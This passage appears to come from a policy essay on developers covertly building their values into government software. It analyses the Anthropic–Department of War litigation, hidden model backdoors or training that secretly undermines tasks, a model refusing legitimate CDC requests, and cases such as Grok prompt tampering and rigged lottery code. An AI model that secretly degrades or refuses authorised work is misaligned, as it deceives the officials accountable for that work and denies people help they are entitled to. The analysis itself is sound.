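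This result is mathematical and rests on simplified assumptions, so it does not measure how often real agencies produce such disparities. But it suggests that a review at the time of purchase is not enough. An official who approved the hierarchical system when there were 70 places might want to reconsider it when there are 20, even though the developer would have done nothing to prompt a second review.

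### What process would have changed for the engineer

A record of decisions gives everyone something to compare the software with. Suppose a contractor's data scientist thinks fraud is a disgrace and sets a threshold of 0.1 in an agency's fraud model. If the agency never discussed the threshold, she can say she had to choose some number and nobody asked. An auditor would find it hard to prove that she lacked authority or hid anything. If the agency had recorded a threshold of 0.5 and its reasons, the 0.1 in the running system would need an explanation. Process therefore makes covert value imposition easier to recognise and reduces the number of choices developers make by default.

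The food assistance engineer's case is different because her agency had already made its decision in a written rule. It also had a log for departures from the rule, and she knew about both. The agency was at fault for not reading the log, but that did not make her edit any less deceptive.

More process would not necessarily have stopped her either. If the state had required an impact assessment, the contractor would probably have supplied the technical answers, and she might have written them herself, saying that the tool required written proof. The public would have commented on a rule the tool did not apply, and a court would have found a well-reasoned record. The agency head would have had even more reason to trust the tool. To catch a developer who lies, someone other than the developer has to compare the software with the record.

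Process also takes money and time. Mulligan and Bamberger describe the existing attempts to bring experts into individual decisions as fragmentary, costly and slow. No county could hold a hearing on each of 800 variables, so it would need to choose the few that matter most, and a developer might well be advising it on that choice. Delay can hurt applicants too. If the program wrongly rejects people whose income records arrive late, they should not have to wait six months for public comments before someone fixes the program.

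Some officials would also rather not make these choices themselves, because an agency head who sets a fraud threshold openly has to say how many honest people she is willing to accuse for each fraud she catches, and her opponents can quote the number. If the vendor sets it, she can blame the vendor. The US Internal Revenue Service has maintained that its predictive modelling is internal enforcement policy and needs no public feedback. The Taxpayer Advocate, an office within the IRS that speaks for taxpayers, asked it to vet the policies in its software as strictly as its written instructions, but did not fully succeed. New York City set up a task force to recommend how to review its automated systems. Two members testified in April 2019 that the city had not identified a single system to them.

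When an official is reluctant to make a decision, it can be unclear whether a developer who makes it is imposing values covertly. If the agency head tells a developer to do whatever seems sensible and not to bother her with it, a developer who follows their own preference is hardly hiding it from her. But she may have lacked the legal power to delegate the decision, and the public still cannot see who made it. The developer can at least send her a written record of the choice, so that she can accept it or object.

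## Whether limits set openly are different

A developer who tells an official in writing that a product will not do something is not covertly imposing values. But an agency that depends on the product may still feel that someone outside government has decided what the agency can do. In 2026, two federal courts considered how far an open limit differs from sabotage in a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025). One court ruled for the company and the other for the department.

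### Anthropic and the Department of War

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's language model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025 the defence department used a version called Claude Gov, obtained through Anthropic's business partners under a special usage policy. The policy allowed some uses that were barred to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

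In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to deal with what AI makes possible. A supplier is well placed to judge how reliable its product is, but its opinion on whether surveillance law is out of date deserves no special weight, because that is a question for legislators.

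On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused publicly. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March.

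The department's reasons came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael argued that by insisting on terms stricter than the law, Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto". He also feared secret interference. Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors", he wrote, and the company might disable it or change its behaviour during a military operation. The department's lawyers later suggested that Anthropic might "poison" its models if it did not get its way. Anthropic had insisted on its terms openly, and Michael did not explain in the memorandum how the company could technically interfere in secret.

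### Contract terms and training

A supplier that objects to a use of its model can forbid that use in the contract, train the model to refuse it openly, or train the model to undermine it secretly. For example, the supplier of the food assistance agency's language model might object to the sixty-day rule, which bars people who recently left a job without a good reason.

| | Contract term | Disclosed training | Undisclosed training |
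|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier does | Forbids the agency to use the model to enforce the rule | Trains the model to decline letters about why people left a job, and tells the agency | Trains the model to accept almost any reason, and tells nobody |
| What happens to an applicant's letter | The agency has promised not to give it to the model, so a caseworker reads it | The model declines it, so a caseworker reads it | The model marks the reason as good |
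| What the agency head knows | The limit and its exact wording | That the limit exists, but not every letter that will trigger it | Nothing |
| What she can do | Negotiate, use caseworkers or buy another model | The same, and test the model before deploying it | Nothing, until someone notices the pattern |

Only the undisclosed training is covert value imposition. If the developer states the limit in a contract or discloses the training, the agency head still decides what the rule is, and she knows that she needs another way to apply it.

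A contract term leaves the agency with the most control, because the model can still do the forbidden task. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the department and could not see what staff typed into Claude, so it might never have found out if the department had broken the policy. Disclosed training takes this control away, because the model declines the task even if the contract allows it.

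Disclosure of training is also never complete. As the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains, Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of general principles, such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. Readers of these principles can predict that Claude will not help make a chemical weapon, but neither they nor Anthropic can predict its answer to every borderline request. An agency can reasonably expect a supplier to disclose what it knows about the model's limits and to pass on what it learns later. Publishing extensively about other things does not excuse hiding a limit that the agency would care about.

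### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

The department relied on two laws, one of them from 2018. Both let it exclude a supplier from certain information technology contracts because of a "supply chain risk", but they define the phrase differently. Challenges under the 2018 law must go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
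|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law that followed concern in 2010 about attacks on military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a covered product |
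| The purpose or effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's operation |
| Ruling | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026: designation set aside | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026: exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

"Any person" who "manipulates" a product might not be hostile, unlike an adversary who subverts a system. But both lists begin with sabotage and malicious functions, and the appeals judges disagreed about how much those words should limit the vaguer ones that follow.

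### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She read § 3252 as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The department had read it in much the same way in 2012, when it described the danger in its instructions as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups.

She then found no reason in the record to expect Anthropic to commit sabotage. Once the department deploys a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and the model does not change on its own. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. Before approving any new model, cloud companies and the department give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. By the time of the ruling, the department had backed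 away from its claim about backdoor access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The department's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin thought the department's own conduct made this hard to believe. On 4 March, two days after finishing his memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here". The government later discussed using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work. Lin also found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements and that the company should have had a chance to respond first.

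The ruling does not establish that a supplier could not hide something in a new model. Lin accepted that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. She argued that this risk came with every supplier, and that Anthropic's openness about its limits did not make secret sabotage by Anthropic any more likely. The record does not show whether the department's tests would find hidden biases, which are difficult to test for.

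The department could argue, with some reason, that a company with strong objections has more motive for sabotage than one that does not care how customers use its product. But a company planning sabotage would have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet. Anthropic refused in public, which lost it the business and made the department more suspicious of every later version of Claude.

### The appeals court's ruling

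The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result a month later. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began with Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks. He wrote that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that a recent dispute over a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

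That dispute began when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report on the opinion, adds that media accounts in the record linked the incident to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin had given the incident little weight because nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop the use and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object.

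The majority gave the words of the 2018 law broad dictionary meanings. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), it took *manipulate* to mean arrange, operate or control skilfully, and *deny* to mean decline to grant or allow. That critique comes from CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. On the majority's reading, a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive or any secrecy. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

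Anthropic's inability to alter deployed models did not help its case. The majority reasoned that the department would need new versions, because it could not rely on AI "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each new version in training. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252, but it disagreed with her about free speech. It found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

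The majority's argument relies heavily on disclosed training, but the two limits in dispute were contract terms. If Anthropic had signed the "all lawful uses" clause, those terms would have been gone, but it could have kept training Claude exactly as before. To connect the two, the department has to worry that a company that insists on a limit in a contract will build it into the next model, which is reasonable. But if Anthropic announced the change, the department could keep the old version while it looked for another supplier, and if Anthropic hid the change, that would be the kind of covert act that Lin had found no reason to expect.

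Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She interpreted "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and the law's history. In passages that CCIA quotes, she concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and subversive acts "carried out through deceptive means", not with a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked. She also objected that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce such a limit is certain to manipulate its product, not just at risk of doing so. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when the legislative history points to different threats.

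Henderson's reading separates disclosed training from undisclosed training, so a supplier would become a supply chain risk at about the point where it began to impose its values covertly. The majority's reading covers both kinds of training, and probably some contract terms too. It has some appeal for an agency that only wants to know whether a tool will work, because a model that stops mid-task is equally useless whether or not the supplier warned anyone. But a warning would have let the agency plan for the problem.

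### The refusals at the CDC

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suit the agency's work. According to Lin, nothing in the record suggests that the CDC thought anyone had set the limits maliciously or even carelessly, or that it was dissatisfied with the fix. The government's lawyers cited the episode repeatedly, and it is presumably one of the stopped tasks the D.C. Circuit had in mind.

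Claude may have refused to answer CDC staff because Anthropic tries to prevent it from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and a scientist studying an outbreak may ask some of the same questions as someone trying to cause one. Anthropic did not hide the general limit. But nobody with authority over public health had decided that CDC staff should go without those answers, and the staff probably learned exactly where the limit was only when Claude refused.

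The episode meets at most some of the tests for covert value imposition. The refusals affected what a government agency could do, and the CDC had not given Anthropic authority to restrict its work. But there is no sign that Anthropic wanted the CDC to go without help, and it fixed the problem promptly once it knew. This looks more like an honest error: a limit meant to stop dangerous users also blocked some legitimate ones.

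Even so, good intentions do not help an epidemiologist who needs an answer during an outbreak. The CDC case therefore supports the majority's concern that well-meant, disclosed training can stop government work without warning. It also supports Lin and Henderson, because the agency could see that Claude was declining the prompts, and the supplier changed the model's behaviour. If Anthropic had instead trained Claude to give the CDC vague or slightly wrong answers about dangerous viruses, staff might have concluded that the model was not very good at biology and never complained.

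The refusals could later have become covert value imposition, as an unnoticed statistical bias can. For that to happen, Anthropic would have had to learn about them, decide that the government should not do that kind of research, and tell the CDC that the refusals were a technical fault Anthropic could not fix. Before buying a model, an agency can partly protect itself by asking which requests the model declines and trying a few hundred of its own typical prompts.

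### Refusing a use and refusing a veto

Anthropic's defenders can argue that an open refusal leaves an official's authority intact. Amodei's public statement accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. If he did, the department could still do anything the law allowed, just without Claude. A supplier may also know things about its product that the buyer doesn't. If Anthropic believed that Claude would make grave mistakes in choosing targets, the department was better off hearing this during a contract negotiation than discovering it in combat.

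Thayer (2026) makes the best argument on the department's side, and he accepts much of this. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the department's position, he agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that takes the business and then reserves control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on. This applies the earlier argument from overhead democracy to a company, since voters who dislike how the government uses surveillance can vote against the president but not against Amodei.

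This argument is stronger when an agency cannot easily change suppliers. Trump's order gave the department six months to phase out Claude. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere and expected to finish that month. Replacing Claude was therefore possible but took about half a year. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Clearinghouse) recounts that the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the designation, partly because it was reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict. If every leading supplier adopted the same limit, switching would also help little, and a few companies would be setting military policy, even if they did so openly.

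How a supplier handles exceptions also matters. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department that it would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to one of the limits. An agency can plan around a fixed limit by choosing another tool for that task, but planning is much harder when the supplier decides case by case during an operation. Anthropic presumably meant the exception as a concession, since the limit would otherwise have applied. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

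These positions are mostly compatible, because a supplier can refuse to sell for a particular use and an agency can refuse to buy on those terms. Lin said that the department was free to choose its AI supplier. The disagreement is about what else an agency may do to a supplier that refuses. Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence, and the government's lawyers conceded in the California case that no statute allowed this. The narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld still prevents contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

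### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. It also argues that he violated due process by skipping the advance notice that Congress required, and that he was punishing the company for its speech. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree, noting that it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

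The petition also describes how the department's case changed. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might interfere with models in use. After Anthropic showed that it could not, the department said its "true concern" was changes the company might make before deploying each new version. This is Anthropic's account, though Lin also found that the department had backed away from its original claim. The new concern is more realistic, because a supplier could add a hidden limit while training a new version, but it also applies to any other supplier the department buys from instead.

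Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A supplier that strongly objected could also sign the "all lawful uses" clause and secretly train the limit into its next model. Neither court found that Anthropic or any other supplier had done this, and a company caught doing it could expect far worse treatment than Anthropic received. But if the law treats an announced limit as a security threat, suppliers have less reason to announce one, especially if they think testers are unlikely to find a hidden one.

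An agency can address hidden changes without deciding whether a supplier is hostile. Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has also turned to contract terms. A rule against unapproved changes would prohibit a poisoned update even from a supplier that had never objected to anything, and it would not penalize a company for limits it stated before signing.

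## Documented cases and the incentives behind them

Neither court in the Anthropic dispute found that a supplier had secretly built its preferences into a government system. None of the best-documented cases of software changing who gets what from government is a proven example either, because in each case at least one of the four tests for covert value imposition fails or remains in doubt.

### Colorado's 900 wrong rules

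In September 2004 Colorado moved all its public benefits programmes to a new computer system. Citron reported in *Technological Due Process* that programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules into it by 2007. One rule denied patients with breast or cervical cancer Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, because of income and asset limits that were not in the law. Another denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, although Colorado law allowed these people to receive them.

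Delays drew attention to the system before its errors did. Applications took so long to process that claimants sued in 2004. They won a preliminary injunction by the end of the year, according to NCLEJ, a legal advocacy group that worked on the case. The court ordered the state to clear the backlog and set up emergency processing for people who had lost benefits because of the new system. If the system had applied its wrong rules promptly, an investigation might have come much later.

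There is no sign that the programmers wanted these results. The drug rule looks like something a person might secretly favour, but a programmer could have coded it in good faith after reading only the federal law, which imposed such a ban by default and let states opt out. Still, if a programmer had added a harsh rule on purpose, it would have been one error among 900, and the state would probably have corrected it without asking why it was there.

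### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to advise officers on whether to detain people facing deportation. Until 5 June 2017 the program could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. On that day ICE removed the release option and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. After that, the program recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

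Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions made just before and just after the change to measure its effect. People arrested in early June were probably much like people arrested in late May, so a sudden shift in outcomes is likely to come from the software. Releases, including those on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. Officers could still overrule the program, but they did so only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to reverse the officers who did. ICE changed the program's flight-risk scores as well as its recommendations, and Hausman could not tell how much each had contributed.

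The developers who made this change were following an order from their superiors. Defense One's *DHS Alters Immigrant ‘Risk-Assessment System’ to Recommend Detention Every Time* (2018) quotes a Department of Homeland Security statement saying that the change brought the program into line with President Trump's executive order on immigration enforcement. The people with authority over detention had asked for the change, so they knew what the software did.

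The public learned of the change about a year later, from news reports. *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, a complaint from the following month, quotes a report in which an ICE spokesman confirmed it. Talbert asks whether ICE should have given public notice first, a criticism of the agency that a developer could not have answered.

Outsiders had struggled to understand the program even before 2017. According to Defense One, it recommended release in only 0.6% of cases between July 2012 and December 2013. A faulty model, an instruction from management, or a developer's private wish to see more people detained could each produce a figure like that. Evans and Koulish (2020) were the first to publish the program's method, in *Manipulating Risk*, after it had been running for about eight years. They concluded that political preferences drove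 the algorithm and that it linked detention to enforcement policy more than to risk. The preferences they describe are those of an administration, but outsiders could not have ruled out a developer's preference before seeing the method.

### "Munchable" contracts at Veterans Affairs

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Sahil Lavingia did part of this work at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans. He was a software engineer with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team. He started on 17 March and wrote a program the next day with help from AI. The program sent roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract to a language model to determine whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it.

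The program marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the list from a source and reported on them in June 2025. It found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the listed contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research.

Lavingia's prompts contained many policy decisions. They told the model to spare "direct patient care" but largely left it to determine what that covered. ProPublica reported in a separate analysis of the prompts that the model flagged a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely. The prompts also listed services that VA employees could supposedly take over, and the model flagged more than 500 contracts for that reason. Lavingia later acknowledged that outside companies might do some of this work better, and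 that a hiring freeze prevented the VA from adding staff to do it.

The program also leaned consistently toward flagging contracts. Every clarification that corrected an earlier error dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought one of these passages probably dated from a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that the program was not aggressive enough. This is some evidence that the team wanted a harsher result, but the president had asked for roughly that. The order did not define patient care, so it is hard to say how far Lavingia exceeded his authority.

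The engineer was open about his choices. In late March he published a version of the program online, including his prompt, and invited people to improve it. He said Elon Musk had given permission. Contractors then wrote to ask him how to keep their contracts, which is one drawback of publishing a rule that people can game. He also said that he gave the list to VA employees and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. But the department was secretive about its decisions, and VA staff told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final ones. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that the department's stonewalling left no reason for confidence that anyone had done the necessary checks.

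### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

Two of Lavingia's DOGE colleagues, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, came closer to covert value imposition. They worked on cuts at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which gives federal grants to scholars and cultural institutions. By law, its chair awards these grants after hearing from an advisory council. The president had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff had already rated each recent grant for its connection to DEI.

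According to *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), a federal court ruling, Fox then searched the grant descriptions for words such as "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He admitted in testimony that these labels reflected his and Cavanaugh's "subjective" views. He next used ChatGPT to look for a connection to DEI in grants that NEH staff had rated as having none.

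Fox submitted 1,162 grant descriptions to ChatGPT, according to a list of court exhibits published by ACLS, one of the scholarly associations that sued. For each one he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The words "at all" set a very low threshold. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs.

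Fox put ChatGPT's answers into the lists he gave Michael McDonald, the acting chairman. Nobody told McDonald that the reasons came from ChatGPT, and he testified that he did not consider AI suitable for the task. Fox also wrote to him that "we're getting pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. McDonald asked them to spare any project whose stated reason showed no link to DEI. They refused, and DOGE staff cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, using notices that carried McDonald's name.

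This clearly affected policy, and Fox and Cavanaugh wanted the result. Their preference came partly from the president's orders, but Adam Wolfson, then McDonald's deputy, said they made clear that they were also looking for anything that did not fit the new administration's priorities. McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that DOGE had no legal power to choose which grants to end, and that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for the classifications. IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* quotes her reply that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument".

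The government appealed on 6 July. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* still listed the case as ongoing in late August, so a higher court may still disagree with the ruling on authority.

Only the fourth test is in doubt. McDonald knew that Fox and Cavanaugh were choosing the grants and roughly what they were looking for, and he wrote to Fox that "it's your decision". They took the decision from him openly, but they did not tell him how they had made it and misled him about who wanted it done quickly. An acting chairman would want to know that a chatbot had written the reasons in front of him. However, the ruling does not establish that Fox kept quiet to stop him from finding out. Fox may have seen ChatGPT as just a convenient way to fill in a column.

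The method came to light only because the grantees sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned keyword searches or AI. McMahon ordered a proper search, which produced about 3,700 more. These documents affected the outcome, because in July 2025 she had not been persuaded that the grantees would show that DOGE exceeded its authority.

### The unauthorised changes to Grok

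Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. In February 2025, users who asked to see its system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, and the company removed it.

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. According to xAI, someone had changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning to produce a particular answer on a political topic, bypassing the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. It did not publicly name the person responsible.

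If xAI's account is accurate, the May change closely resembled covert value imposition. An employee secretly changed a few lines of text without authority, and Grok started to express a political view. But Grok was a consumer product, and no government official was responsible for its answers. The account comes entirely from xAI, which had an interest in blaming a single employee. Two months after the change, the company launched a version for government and announced a defence department contract worth up to $200 million. Nothing suggests that the earlier changes affected that version, though someone could alter a government product in the same way.

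Both changes were easy to spot, because anyone who asked for the prompt could see one, and the other made Grok talk about South Africa in conversations about sport. An instruction to be slightly more sceptical of applicants' letters would not have stood out.

### Eddie Tipton's lottery code

A lottery fraud is the clearest proof that an insider can hide code in a government system. Eddie Tipton was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which is owned by state lotteries, and he helped write the software that picked winning numbers. He added code that made the numbers predictable on three dates a year, if the draw also fell on certain days of the week and after a certain time. The software behaved normally in every other draw, so a tester who ran it on an ordinary day would have found nothing wrong. Tipton and his associates won prizes in several states between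 2005 and 2011.

Investigators caught Tipton because of a ticket for a $16.5 million jackpot in Iowa. Lawyers tried to claim the prize for a company in Belize, then withdrew the claim when the lottery insisted on knowing who had bought the ticket. In 2014 investigators released a video of the buyer in a convenience store, and colleagues recognised him as Tipton. A jury convicted him in 2015, before anyone had found the code. Forensic experts later discovered it on a machine that the Wisconsin lottery had used, and in 2017 he pleaded guilty and was sentenced to up to 25 years.

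Tipton had no authority for what he did and went to great lengths to conceal it, but he wanted money rather than a change in policy. His motive also helped investigators, because he could profit only if somebody collected a prize, whereas a developer who secretly directs benefits to strangers never has to collect anything.

### What the lack of a proven case is worth

| Case | Affects policy? | Developer wants it as policy? | Lacks authority? | Conceals it from the official? | What exposed it |
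|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado benefits | Yes | No sign of it | Yes | No sign of it | Delays and a lawsuit |
| ICE detention tool | Yes | The agency did | No | No | News reports a year later |
| VA contracts | Yes | Partly | Unclear | No | A leak, and the engineer's own publication |
| Humanities grants | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the government has appealed | The method, but not the decision | A lawsuit |
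| Grok, May 2025 | Not a government system | Probably | Yes, according to xAI | Yes, but from the company | Bizarre answers |
| Lottery numbers | No | No, he wanted money | Yes | Yes | A jackpot nobody would openly claim |

In most of these cases the software hurt people who could complain, or did something strange in public. A careful developer would avoid both. The engineer in the food assistance example made a strict rule more generous, so the affected families have no reason to sue, and the taxpayers who pay for the change cannot tell that it happened.

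A harsh edit is more likely to cause complaints, but the agency can settle them without finding out what the developer intended. If a program wrongly rejects people, a court can order the agency to pay them whether the cause was malice or a typing error. The developer will say it was an error, and the code will usually be consistent with that. Tipton's code was an exception, because there is no innocent reason for a lottery to become predictable on three dates a year.

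The lack of proven cases is weak evidence that hidden edits are rare. Suppose developers have made *N* hidden edits, and investigators expose and prove each one with probability *d*, independently of the others. The chance that none has been proven is then (1 − *d*)^*N*. If *d* is 1%, there is a 37% chance of no proven case among 100 hidden edits, and it would take about 300 edits to reduce that chance to 5%. If *d* is 10%, about 30 would be enough. Nobody knows what *d* is for government software, but the cases above suggest that it is low for edits that nobody complains about.

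We would expect the same silence if no developer had ever done this. We therefore cannot tell from the record whether covert value imposition is common or almost unknown. It makes sense to ask instead when a developer would have reason to try it.

### When a hidden edit pays

Economists and political scientists often describe delegation as a relationship between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it and knows more about the work. Here the agency head is the principal and the developer is the agent. Let *V* be the value that the developer places on getting their preferred policy, *p* the chance that the agency detects the edit, and *F* the penalty if it does. In the simplest version, a hidden edit is worth making when

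*V* > *p* × *F*.

Suppose the food assistance engineer would give up $50 of her own money to help one family, and her edit helps 4,000 families. Then *V* is $200,000. If losing her job and reputation would cost her $300,000, the agency needs at least a two-in-three chance of catching her to deter her. For a caseworker who cares just as much and faces the same penalty, but handles only 1% of the families, *V* is $2,000, so a detection rate of 0.67% is enough. Software multiplies the number of people a single decision affects while the penalty stays about the same, so supervision that worked for caseworkers may be far too weak for developers.

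The example probably exaggerates the difference, because few people care a hundred times as much about 4,000 families as about 40. It also assumes the engineer would lie whenever lying served their goals, though most people dislike deceiving their colleagues. Even so, only a very large adjustment would make the two cases equal.

The engineer also has the option of objecting openly. If *q* is the chance that the agency agrees to change the rule and *c* is what it costs her to ask, an open objection is worth *qV* − *c* to her, and she will prefer the hidden edit when

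*V* − *pF* > *qV* − *c*.

Suppose asking costs her the equivalent of $5,000 in time and awkwardness. If the agency detects 20% of hidden edits, making one is worth $140,000 to her, so she will object openly only if she expects at least a 73% chance of success. If the agency detects 40%, that threshold falls to 43%. No agency should accept three-quarters of its engineers' objections just to keep them honest. It can take objections more seriously, as O'Leary recommends, but by this estimate it also needs a reasonable chance of catching engineers who make hidden edits.

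Openness can be risky. Lavingia lost his job at DOGE after giving a magazine interview about his work, although officials have not publicly explained why. Fox and Cavanaugh, however, had little to fear from the NEH because they had political backing. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports that Cavanaugh, when asked whether he regretted that people had lost income, said no, because reducing the deficit was more important. He valued the result highly and the agency could not punish him, so he had little need to hide it. Secrecy is more useful to a developer whom the accountable official could overrule or dismiss.

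### Loyal staff and zealots

Supervision does not seem to be the main thing that keeps public servants in line. Supervisors see very little of what their staff do, yet Brehm and Gates (1997) found little sabotage, which they defined as deliberately working against a superior's policy. *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* draws on surveys of federal employees and social workers, and on records kept by observers who accompanied police officers. Most staff worked hard, and their supervisors' rewards and punishments explained less of this than their colleagues' expectations and their own views of whether the work was worthwhile.

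This is the best reason to think that covert value imposition is uncommon. Most developers of a benefits system probably have no strong objection to its rules, so for them *V* is close to zero and the chance of detection hardly matters. But the evidence is likely to miss secret saboteurs, who are unlikely to confess in a survey or misbehave in front of an observer. It is also decades old and mostly concerns people whose colleagues could see them at work. A contractor's engineer may have colleagues who have never read the rules she is coding and would not notice if she changed one.

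Caring about the work can also cause trouble when staff disagree with a policy. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) uses a mathematical model to explain why agencies may end up with people who have strong views. Expertise in a policy area takes effort to acquire, and much of it is worthless outside government. Public pay does not usually reward that effort, so "slackers", who do not care about policy, have no reason to become experts. "Zealots" do care, and will make the effort if they expect to use their expertise to influence policy. A legislature that wants expert staff therefore has to offer them some discretion, which attracts people with policy preferences of their own.

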